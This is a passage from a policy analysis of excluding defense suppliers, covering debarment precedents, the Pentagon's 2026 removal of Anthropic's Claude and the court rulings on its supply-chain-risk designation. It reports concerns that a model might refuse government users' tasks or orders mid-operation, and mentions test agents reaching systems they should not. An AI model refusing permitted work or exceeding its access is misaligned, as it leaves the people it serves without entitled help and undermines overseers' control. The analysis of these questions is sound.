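Supporters of a bar can accept these figures and still defend the broad rule, which is worthwhile if one failure does more than 16 times as much damage as losing one sound supplier. The theft of military secrets could easily be that damaging. But officials would still have to explain why they chose exclusion over a less expensive measure, such as extra monitoring. Suppose that monitoring a company costs a twentieth as much as losing a supplier and prevents half of the failures. Monitoring all 208 companies would then cost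 about as much as losing 10 suppliers and would prevent 6 failures. The weaker the evidence against a company, the stronger the case for a measure that does less harm if the company is sound.

The balance between correct and wrongful exclusions also depends heavily on how common failures are. If 20 percent of the suppliers were going to fail, the broad rule would correctly exclude 120 companies and wrongly exclude 160, a much less lopsided result. Given the 2026 intrusions, frontier AI may be closer to this case than most industries. But if failures are that common, officials should want close supervision of every developer, including those with clean records.

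Real suppliers, unlike those in the example, also differ in size. GAO found that at least 727 of about 114,000 defense contractors, roughly 1 percent, had willful or repeated violations of federal safety or wage law between fiscal years 2015 and 2019. Those companies held about 12 percent of the Defense Department's contract dollars. A rule that affects few companies can therefore affect a much larger share of what the military buys.

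### Which parts of a record deserve weight

An earlier failure in the same kind of work is probably the best predictor of a later one. In September 2026 Honeywell Aerospace agreed to pay about $2 million to settle allegations that it had not met cybersecurity requirements on defense contracts, according to the law blog Subject to Inquiry. The allegations remain unproven, and the sum is tiny for a company of Honeywell's size. An official deciding whether to trust Honeywell with sensitive data should still give that settlement more weight than a far larger one over wages or advertising.

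A fault that the company left in place after a warning deserves more weight than a new one. In safety inspections, the Labor Department classifies a violation as "repeated" if the employer has committed the same or a substantially similar one before. Officials could apply this distinction to the German website and Hugging Face intrusions if investigators find that they had the same cause.

The Justice Department's 2022 guidance gives the most weight to recent criminal resolutions in the United States, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. The guidance also singles out misconduct by the same managers, and generally discounts criminal cases more than ten years old and civil cases more than five years old. These are prosecutors' judgments about blame, and nobody has tested them as predictions. They make sense for both purposes, because a company whose leadership has changed is no longer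 entirely the company that committed the misconduct.

The case for weighing dishonesty heavily rests more on reasoning than on statistics. Officials often depend on a supplier's own account of an incident, so its past honesty matters even if they can't quantify the risk. No study cited here shows that a company that misled consumers will mislead the military, and Huang and colleagues found no link between accounting fraud and lost contracts.

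Copyright, monopoly and most privacy cases deserve little weight as predictors of failure in national security work unless they involved deception or the destruction of evidence. Officials may care about them for reasons other than the risk of failure.

#### Companies with short records

OpenAI dates from 2015, Anthropic from 2021 and xAI from 2023, and all three have been doing significant national security work for only a few years. A clean record over such a short time is very weak evidence of reliability. A company with a 20 percent chance of a serious failure every year, which would be alarming in a defense supplier, would still have about a 51 percent chance of avoiding one for three years. Over 15 years, that chance would fall to less than 4 percent. An old company with no serious failures has therefore given stronger evidence of its reliability than a new company can have given yet.

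For the same reason, a single failure is hard to interpret. A young company that has had one may be careless, or it may be careful and have had bad luck early.

Officials can get more evidence by asking about minor failures. Serious failures are rare, but a developer running thousands of tests will have many minor ones, such as an agent that reached a system it shouldn't have or an employee who kept access for too long. Its internal logs should show how quickly staff noticed each one, whom they told and whether it happened again. Even a three-year-old company will have enough minor failures for officials to see a pattern.

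## What happened when the government excluded suppliers it relied on

Officials may have good reason to exclude a company but still need what it sells. People who put military need first expect this to happen often with AI because there are few frontier developers. The closest precedents involve established contractors, but in 2026 the Department of Defense set one involving an AI company when it removed Anthropic's Claude from its systems.

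| Company | Misconduct | What officials did | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Employees had a rival's documents during a 1998 rocket competition | The Air Force suspended three space units | July 2003 to March 2005 |
| WorldCom (MCI) | Accounting fraud of about $11 billion | GSA proposed to debar the company | July 2003 to January 2004 |
| BP | Crimes connected with the Deepwater Horizon disaster | The EPA suspended the company | November 2012 to March 2014 |
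| RTX | Overcharging for weapons, and bribery in Qatar | Prosecutors imposed penalties and a monitor; no agency announced an exclusion | October 2024 |

### Rockets, telephone lines and fuel

In 1998 the Air Force split its orders for a new generation of large rockets between Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V, and Boeing got most of the launches. Investigators later found that Boeing employees had held thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents during the competition. In 2003 the Air Force moved seven of Boeing's launches, worth about $1 billion, to Lockheed and suspended the three Boeing units involved. The rest of Boeing, including the divisions that built military aircraft, could still win contracts.

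The Air Force could punish one supplier this severely because it had a second rocket, Lockheed's Atlas V. But Lockheed had no Atlas V launch pad on the West Coast, where the military launches satellites into orbits that pass over the poles, and the first Atlas V did not fly from there until March 2008. In the meantime, the Air Force granted waivers to buy particular launches from the suspended units, including some for GPS satellites.

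The Air Force lifted the suspension after 20 months, once Boeing had strengthened its ethics program and signed an administrative agreement. In 2006 Boeing paid $615 million to settle this case and another over its hiring of an Air Force purchasing official. By then, Boeing and Lockheed had agreed to merge their rocket businesses into a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. Weak commercial demand for launches probably drove the merger more than the scandal did. Still, the merger left the Air Force with one seller of large launches until it certified SpaceX in 2015, so during those years it could not have responded to similar misconduct by moving launches to a competitor.

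The telephone company WorldCom admitted accounting fraud in June 2002 but kept winning federal work for the next year, including a contract to build a small mobile network in Baghdad. GSA proposed debarment only in July 2003, after senators had asked why it had not acted. The proposal immediately stopped new contracts but left existing ones in place. WorldCom, by then renamed MCI, was one of two companies that carried most of the government's long-distance calls. GSA ended the exclusion five months later with a three-year administrative agreement. New managers had replaced those responsible for the fraud, which made present responsibility easier to argue than it would be at a company still run by its founder.

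BP's case shows that dependence on a supplier can deter officials from trying to exclude it. Jeanne Pascal, an EPA lawyer who had handled BP's earlier offenses, told ProPublica in 2010 that she had considered a wider debarment years before the Gulf spill. She learned that BP supplied about 80 percent of the fuel for US forces in the Middle East and that the Pentagon could use its exception to keep buying from BP, so she tried to negotiate better conduct from the company instead.

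The EPA did suspend BP in 2012, a year after US troops left Iraq. The military kept receiving fuel under existing contracts, but BP could not win new fuel contracts or drilling leases for about 15 months. Within days of settling with the EPA, it was bidding for leases in the Gulf of Mexico again. There is no public sign that the suspension left any unit short of fuel, which is a reason to doubt that the earlier fear was fully justified, though the military's needs had also fallen by then.

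In October 2024, RTX agreed to pay more than $950 million because its subsidiary Raytheon, a missile maker, had bribed an official in Qatar and given the US government false cost information on contracts that included Patriot air defense systems. The Department of Defense had overpaid by about $111 million. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges for three years and required an independent monitor. Under the contracting rules, a deferred prosecution counts as a conviction, and fraud on a government contract is a listed cause for debarment, so officials had clear grounds to exclude the company. But no other company could quickly have taken over the Patriot system, which Ukraine and other countries were also waiting for. The monitor gave the government some protection without interrupting production.

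### Whether some contractors are too big to debar

Critics use the phrase "too big to debar" for outcomes like RTX's. Agencies do exclude many contractors. The Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee, which coordinates the agencies' work and reports to Congress, counted about 1,900 debarments and 1,000 suspensions in fiscal year 2014, and about 1,250 debarments and 400 suspensions in fiscal year 2020. But many of these actions were against individuals or small firms, and one case can produce several, so the totals are very weak evidence of how agencies treat the companies they depend on.

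*Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) examines how share prices moved when news broke of defense fraud investigations, indictments and suspensions in the 1980s and early 1990s. Companies outside the 100 largest defense contractors lost a substantial part of their value. The largest contractors lost much less and kept more of their government revenue afterward. Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk concluded that influential contractors get lighter penalties.

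At least some of this has a less sinister explanation. A large contractor often owns the only factory that can make a weapon, so excluding the company would hurt the government. That explanation would not comfort a small competitor who lost everything over a similar offense. Sparing large contractors for this reason also encourages them to make themselves hard to replace.

In *FCPA Sanctions: Too Big to Debar?* (2011), a law review article about companies that bribe foreign officials, Drury Stevenson and Nicholas Wagoner argued that large companies can treat fines as a business cost, and that a credible threat of exclusion would deter them more. Making that threat credible is difficult, because a company that knows it is the only supplier can expect the agency head to sign a waiver.

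Size is a poor guide to whether an AI developer could escape exclusion. OpenAI and Anthropic receive far less defense money than RTX, but they might still be hard to exclude because only four proprietary models are good enough for national security work, according to the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley. The government could lose one of the four and still have a choice. If it applied a strict integrity standard evenly, it might lose two or three at once, and the remaining companies would then have the bargaining power that RTX has over the Patriot.

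### How the department replaced Claude

The department excluded Anthropic over contract terms, not misconduct, but removing a supplier takes the same practical work whatever the reason. This is the only known case of the US military removing a frontier model it was already using widely.

Claude had a head start on classified networks partly because it was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, the largest part of the Pentagon's main cloud program, according to a defense official cited in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026). In late February it was the only frontier model on the classified networks. People familiar with the dispute expected replacing it to take at least three months and possibly a year or more. Some commands were still being asked how much they used Claude, so the department was planning to remove it without yet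 knowing how widely it was used.

#### Seven months instead of six

Hegseth announced the ban on February 27 and allowed six months. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline moved from August 27 to September 2 and then to September 29, as the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued one memo and then a nearly identical one. The Air Force took seven weeks to pass on the second memo, and its research laboratory took another seven to send contractors a formal notice. By then more than half of the 180 days had passed, although some contractors had heard earlier.

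By early October, a little over seven months after the announcement, the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report in Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

Accounts of the last stage differ. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters in September that all the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". But 吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, recounts that several people told the BBC the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran. Both could be true if the military still used Claude in systems other than Maven. Officials may also have counted a system as moved once a new model was available in it, while some users kept using the old one.

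#### What had to change

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was "simple to swap out the models". Changing the software and habits that staff had built around Claude was slower. Maven contained prompts and workflows (automated sequences of tasks) that developers had written with Anthropic's coding tool, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of the system, according to Air Force Times (2026). Staff also had to reconfigure the data going into the new models, check that the results were sound, and work out how to share data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude.

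Replacements also needed security approval. Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, told Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The department finished much sooner. It may have hurried the approvals, or Saunders may have had in mind a larger change than putting a new model into an already approved system. If the department hurried, it took on extra risk that does not appear in any budget.

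Contractors, by contrast, first had to find out where they used Claude. A company might buy software from a second company that relied on a third, and only the third would know that it used Anthropic's model. Some contractors found Claude quickly. Labrynth, a small firm that makes permit and compliance software, had moved its customer products from Claude to Google's Gemini by late March, according to Washington Technology's *Vendors struggle to navigate the Anthropic ban's fallout*. Its head of product worried more about losing Claude for writing code, which affected everything the firm made.

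#### What it cost

No total cost appears to be public. People mostly described losing time. One official told Air Force Times that staff had gone back to searching large sets of data by hand in Microsoft Excel. Developers lost the AI agents they had built to sort through data. Some staff deliberately delayed the switch, and some offices kept a way to return to Claude in case the dispute ended, so part of the government was putting resources into both leaving and staying.

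Changing models may also have done less visible harm by causing mistakes. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that she worried about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too readily, in the first months after the switch. Staff who had used Claude for a year knew which of its answers to double-check. They would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. No public evidence shows whether this happened.

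Officials who supported the change say little was lost. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS that the change had not hampered operations, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. Sankar had an interest in reassuring his customer. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. But in March, a contractor had complained to Air Force Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both accounts may be accurate, since developers released new versions in between.

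The department collected better evidence than this but did not release it. In March, 25 heavy AI users across five regional commands began comparing models from OpenAI, Google and others for the department, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). A senior official said the users had objected less than expected. The models answered the same prompts differently, and each did best with prompts adapted to it. The official declined to share any scores, so outsiders can't tell whether soldiers got an equally good tool or only one they were willing to use.

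The replacement also depended on agreements that the department had signed with other developers in 2025 and 2026. If the ban had come a year earlier, the department might not have had as good a replacement within seven months.

#### The exceptions

Davies's first memo allowed exemptions, but only she could grant them. A unit had to show that the work was critical and directly supported national security operations, that no viable alternative existed, and that it had a plan to reduce the risk, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. She would grant exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported. These conditions are stricter than the contracting rules, which require only that an agency head give a compelling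 reason in writing.

At least one part of the department apparently wanted Anthropic's newest model enough to use it during the ban. Two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in April that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a powerful model known for finding security flaws in software. The public doesn't know whether the agency had an exemption. If it did, the exemption process worked as designed. If not, an agency inside the department was ignoring a rule that the department called vital to national security.

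### Models, rockets and fuel compared

Fuel is the easiest of these products to replace. Any refiner can make jet fuel to the military's specification, and pilots will not notice a change of refiner. Delivery is harder, since few companies may be able to bring enough fuel to a particular base in a war zone. Rockets are much harder to replace because engineers design a satellite and its launch around each other, a new pad takes years to prepare, and one failed launch can destroy a satellite that took a decade to build.

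An AI model is somewhere between them. A cloud provider can copy one onto a classified server in minutes, and no factory limits how many copies the military runs, though computing power might. Approvals, rebuilding software and retraining take longer, but they took months in total for Claude, while the Atlas V's West Coast pad took years. Rival models also improve quickly, so even an inferior substitute may catch up with the excluded model within a few months, which the Delta IV's competitor could not do.

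This comparison could become less favorable. Kahn described Claude's role on classified networks as that of a chatbot on top of other software, with no ability to fire a weapon. When a chatbot is replaced, its users have to learn a new tool. An agent that runs supply orders or cyber defenses on its own would be harder to replace, because it may follow routines that nobody has written down or fully understands. The more work the military hands to such agents, the less reliable the seven months will be as a guide, unless officials insist that developers and contractors build systems that allow the model to be changed.

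The department now wants several models instead of one. People usually discuss a second supplier as protection against a company that falls behind or refuses a contract term. A second supplier also makes integrity rules enforceable, because an official can realistically exclude a dishonest company only if another is ready to replace it.

### Exclusions narrower than a full ban

Officials in these cases could usually choose a penalty short of a full ban. The Air Force, for example, excluded only three units of Boeing. Officials with doubts about Grok could likewise exclude SpaceX's AI business and keep buying its rockets. This approach would not let the government keep buying what it needs from OpenAI or Anthropic, because each company depends on one family of models. A partial ban could also fail to address the misconduct if the company's most senior leaders made the bad decisions, since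 they would still run the divisions that can sell to the government.

Officials can also exclude a product from certain uses. A model with a poor record on false or inconsistent answers might be acceptable for drafting routine documents but not for choosing targets. The original ban on Anthropic was broader. Hegseth's announcement forbade military contractors any commercial activity with the company, and the department later narrowed this to work on defense contracts. Contractors could then use Claude for their civilian customers, which the department had no obvious security reason to prevent.

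A suspension or debarment usually stops new work but lets existing contracts continue, as it did with WorldCom and BP. That approach would have avoided most of the disruption of 2026, because nobody would have had to remove Claude from a working system by a fixed date. The department could have switched suppliers as its contracts ran out.

A ban on new work would hurt sooner with AI than with fuel, though, because a frontier model may be outdated within months. If the excluded developer's contract covered only the current version, or if its spending limit ran out, the military would soon be using an old model or writing justifications for an upgrade. To keep this option mild, officials would have to decide in advance whether updates and security fixes count as new work. A fix for a dangerous fault surely should not have to wait for a debarring official's approval.

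Waivers are the most flexible option and the easiest to abuse. The Air Force's waivers for Boeing covered particular launches, so each one ended when the rocket flew, but a waiver for an AI model has no natural end. Davies's conditions partly make up for this, because a unit that must submit a plan and prove that it has no alternative will find it harder to request waivers out of habit. An expiry date and a requirement to test a substitute before any renewal would also help.

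Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, were debarred for late reporting, and the department let an Army command keep using a Larkfield model. A sensible waiver might last six months, cover one named task, give the command's staff access to Larkfield's incident logs, and require a trial of two other models before it expired. The command would keep its tool, and Larkfield would know that the Army was looking for a replacement.

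## Whether the power to exclude can be kept from misuse

Giving integrity records more weight gives officials more discretion. An official who may refuse a developer over broad doubts about its integrity can also use such doubts as a pretext to refuse a company the president dislikes. Presidents of both parties have tried to widen the grounds for exclusion since 2000. In 2026 the Department of Defense used a different power, the supply chain risk designation, against Anthropic.

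### Two attempts to count violations of ordinary law

In December 2000, in the last weeks of the Clinton administration, the FAR Council rewrote the responsibility standard so that a satisfactory record of integrity expressly included obeying the law, including tax, labor, environmental, antitrust and consumer protection laws. Contracting officers had to consider all relevant and credible information but give the most weight to violations that a court or agency had ruled on in the previous three years. One violation would not normally disqualify a company, but repeated, pervasive or significant violations might.

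This rule would have covered much more of the AI developers' records than the current one does. For example, an officer applying it today would have to consider Google's two monopoly rulings, because both are less than three years old.

Supporters argued that companies that broke safety or wage laws could underbid those that obeyed them, and that the government should not reward this. They also said that contracting officers already had to judge integrity and that the rule only clarified what to examine. Business groups, which sued to block the rule, called it "blacklisting" and objected that officers had no training in environmental or labor law, so two officers could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. They also feared that unions would file complaints to put an employer's contracts at risk. Vice President Al Gore had promised the change to union leaders in 1997, which made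 the rule look like a favor to a political ally.

The rule took effect on January 19, 2001, the day before George W. Bush became president. The new administration suspended it in April and revoked it in December. The council's main reasons were that the rule gave officers too little guidance to prevent arbitrary or abusive decisions, and that nobody had shown that its benefits justified its costs.

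President Obama tried a narrower version in July 2014 with the Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order, which covered only labor law. A company bidding for a contract worth more than $500,000 would have to disclose its violations of 14 federal labor laws and equivalent state laws from the previous three years, then update the list every six months during the contract. Each agency would have an adviser on labor compliance, and Labor Department guidance explained which violations counted as serious, repeated, willful or pervasive. Companies could also explain what they had done to fix the problem.

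These features answered most of the objections to the 2000 rule. But the order also required companies to disclose findings they were still contesting, such as a safety citation under appeal. Business groups said officials would hold accusations against companies that had not yet had a hearing. Supporters replied that investigators had already examined the evidence, that appeals could take years, and that disclosure did not automatically disqualify a company.

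Marcia Crone, a federal judge in Texas, blocked most of the rules in October 2016, the day before they were due to take effect. She concluded that they probably exceeded the president's authority and forced companies to publicize contested accusations against themselves. In March 2017 Congress voted the rules down and President Trump revoked the order. Agencies can't issue substantially the same rules again unless Congress passes a new law.

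Neither attempt lasted long enough to show whether officers would have abused the power. Given that history, a company deciding whether to spend money on compliance could reasonably expect the next president to undo any grounds for exclusion added through presidential power. That expectation weakens the deterrent that supporters of a bar want.

### Debarment over diversity programs

A president can also reverse the grounds for exclusion. From 1965 until January 2025, a company could lose its eligibility for federal contracts by violating a presidential order on equal employment, which required larger contractors to have affirmative action programs. Trump revoked that order and told agencies to make contractors certify that they ran no diversity programs that violated anti-discrimination law. In 2026 agencies began adding a contract clause against discriminatory diversity programs, and a company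 that breaks it can be debarred.

Supporters can say that discriminating by race is already illegal, and that a company that breaks a clause it agreed to has failed the government as a customer. Debarment for breaking the clause still involves the usual notice, standard of proof and mitigating factors. Critics can reply that people disagree about where lawful outreach ends and illegal preference begins, and that the officials who decide may oppose diversity programs in general. If Larkfield, the fictional developer, ran a mentoring program aimed at Black engineers but open to everyone, its lawyers might advise closing it to be safe.

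People who want to use debarment to punish privacy or labor violations should expect a later government to use it for purposes they oppose. Supporters of the diversity clause have the same reason for caution.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The department's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of how officials might use a broad power to exclude an AI developer, and of how well the courts can check them, although it did not involve debarment or an integrity record.

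#### The disagreement over two limits

Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see directly how the department used Claude.

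In the fall of 2025, the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The department asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

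The department held that the government, not a supplier, decides how the military fights within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If accurate, this is a serious objection, because no commander would want to depend on a phone call to a supplier during an operation. The court treated the remark as an offer to allow exceptions and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in military decisions.

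On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. He gave the company three days to accept the department's terms. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats conflicted, because he was proposing to label Anthropic too dangerous to use while considering forcing it to supply a model the department wanted.

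Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company "radical left" and "woke". About an hour later, Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal", directed the department to designate it a supply chain risk, and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. That week, the department's agreement to use Grok on classified networks also became public, even though several governments were investigating images the chatbot had generated.

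#### Two designations

Michael wrote the department's risk analysis, a four-page memo, on March 2, three days after Hegseth had ordered the designations. He argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Hegseth signed the designations on March 3.

He used two statutes. Section 3252, a defense purchasing law that Congress passed over concerns about sabotaged computer equipment, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Section 4713, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the 2018 act), refers to "any person" instead of an adversary and covers the risk that the person might "manipulate" a product's operation.

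Separate courts hear challenges under the two laws. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic did so on March 9 and sued in California the same day over the section 3252 designation and the orders of February 27.

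The section 3252 case could have ended before a judge looked at the facts, because that law blocks court review when the government limits what it discloses about a designation. An analysis in Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the restriction. But the department filed its whole record in open court.

#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had given it no chance to respond before they acted. She also found that the section 3252 designation violated the statute and lacked a reasoned basis.

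Lin concluded that Congress wrote the statute with covert acts in mind, such as hidden malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. She reasoned that stubbornness does not make a supplier a potential adversary, because otherwise the law would place no real limit on the defense secretary.

The government's argument about sabotage had also changed during the case. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic submitted detailed evidence that it can't access, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The department also tests each new model before using it. The government did not dispute this evidence and argued instead that a future version might arrive already tampered with. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Its case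 against Anthropic in particular then rested on a loss of trust.

Lin did not think officials had acted as if they feared sabotage. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model.

The department had also skipped required steps. Section 3252 allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the department must tell Congress which ones it considered. Hegseth's letters to Congress did not discuss any. The department's rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was also Anthropic's counterpart in the negotiations. The department said a reorganization had given his office this task.

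The government had reasonable arguments on some of these points. It said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract term without saying so publicly, and that its continued negotiations after the company's public statements showed that speech was not the problem. It also cited a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the commercial version, and that nothing in the record suggested the refusals were malicious or that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's response.

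*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made the policy case for the department. Thayer agreed that invoking national security should not end a court's review, but argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms, but a weaker reason to forbid a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude in its payroll department. Hegseth's original announcement, read literally, did forbid this, and the government conceded that it had no legal authority for that part.

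Lin's ruling does not require the department to buy or use Claude.

#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the department from the start. In April, it refused to pause the designation under the 2018 act while it heard the case. In its order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

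At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on how unpredictable AI models are, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the designation a "spectacular overreach" and saw no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic's lawyer argued that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude.

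In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department on September 25. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote for the majority that the department had "ample support" for finding that the continued use of Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the 2018 act.

Much of the majority's reasoning concerned how the model behaves, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Claude had more than once refused tasks that government users requested. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. Reuters reported that the judges took seriously Hegseth's warning that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail.

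The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported regulating AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair opportunity to contest the exclusion. Katsas wrote that the president and the defense secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks".

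Henderson dissented. She appears to have thought that Anthropic fell outside the 2018 act's definition of a supply chain risk. This reading is based on her comments in May and on the summary of her opinion in Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which seems to be missing a "not". On that reading, a supplier that openly states its limits and shows no sign of malice is not the danger that Congress had in mind.

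Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority, arguing that it relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described the threats the law was meant to address. In the statute, "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", which suggests something more hostile than the everyday meaning. In everyday English, a company can "manipulate" a product by building in limits that it announces to everyone. I find Henderson's reading more natural, though the phrase "any person" makes the 2018 act broader than section 3252.

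The majority's concern about reliability does not depend on sabotage. Even if Anthropic can't alter an installed model, that model could still refuse an order at a critical moment because of how Anthropic trained it. The department can test for such refusals but may not find them all. The problem extends beyond Anthropic, since a draft of OpenAI's agreement also included a request for "minimal refusal rates." Judging that risk acceptable from one supplier but not another requires comparing them, and the four-page memo in the California case included no tests of Claude against its rivals.

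#### What the rulings decided

The D.C. Circuit upheld a judgment about future risk. It did not find that Anthropic had broken a law, violated its contract or sabotaged anything, and the department did not need to prove any of these. An official who later counted the ruling as part of Anthropic's integrity record would be misreading it. The pirated books and the intrusions during testing do belong on that record, but the ruling has no bearing on them.

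Both rulings can stand because they concern separate designations under separate laws. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Lin's ruling struck down the section 3252 designation and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive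 branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court can refuse a rehearing without giving reasons. In California, the government's appeal against Lin's temporary order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### How a designation differs from debarment

A designation and a debarment can both cost a company its military business, but the company has very different protections under each.

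| | Debarment | Section 3252 designation | Designation under the 2018 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must find | Misconduct that affects present responsibility | A risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system | A risk that any person will sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Notice | Written notice and 30 days to respond, but new contracts stop at once | The statute doesn't require notice beforehand | 30 days to respond before the decision, unless the need is urgent |
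| Evidence | More likely than not, or a conviction or judgment | Written finding based on a risk assessment | Written finding based on a risk assessment |
| Mitigating factors | 17 listed factors | None listed, but officials must rule out less intrusive measures | None listed, but officials must rule out less intrusive measures |
| Duration | Generally up to three years | No limit | No limit, but the agency must review it every year |
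| Court review | Yes | Yes, unless the government limits disclosure | Yes, in the D.C. Circuit |

Debarment covers more of the government, since a designation by the Defense Department does not bind civilian agencies. But a designation can disrupt the military more, because it can force a product out of systems already running.

The differences make some sense for the threats Congress had in mind. If a foreign intelligence service has hidden malicious code in a router, officials shouldn't have to warn the manufacturer and wait 30 days before acting. They also can't prove that a future act of sabotage is more likely than not, and a history of good behavior would not reassure them.

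These reasons do not apply well to a domestic company in an open contract dispute. Anthropic knew that the department objected to its terms, so notice would not have revealed a secret investigation. Notice would have helped the department correct a mistake, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to shut off an installed model. The company received a short letter on March 4 and did not receive the determination at issue in the D.C. Circuit case until March 19, according to its brief to that court (Anthropic, 2026). It received the department's decision on its request to reconsider by June 4, three months after the exclusion took effect.

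The department would have had trouble finding grounds to debar Anthropic, because declining a contract term is not a listed cause and would be hard to fit under the catch-all clause. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, observed that the department used the rarely invoked 2018 act instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary purchasing channels.

Officials who want to exclude a company have a reason to choose a designation over debarment when their evidence of misconduct is weak. Tighter debarment rules would not prevent this and might encourage it, so any safeguards need to cover both powers.

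### Safeguards that either side could accept

People who want to bar companies with serious records disagree with people who prioritize military need about when to exclude a supplier. But both groups have reason to want limits on how officials use the power to exclude, because neither can be sure who will hold it in five years.

#### Published criteria

An agency could publish the kinds of conduct that might lead to exclusion, how recent the conduct must be, and what a company can do to become eligible again. The 2014 order came close to this for labor law. For AI developers, the list might include deceiving the government about an incident, failing to fix a fault after a specific warning, and repeated security failures. The agency would also have to explain why a company met the criteria when its competitors did not.

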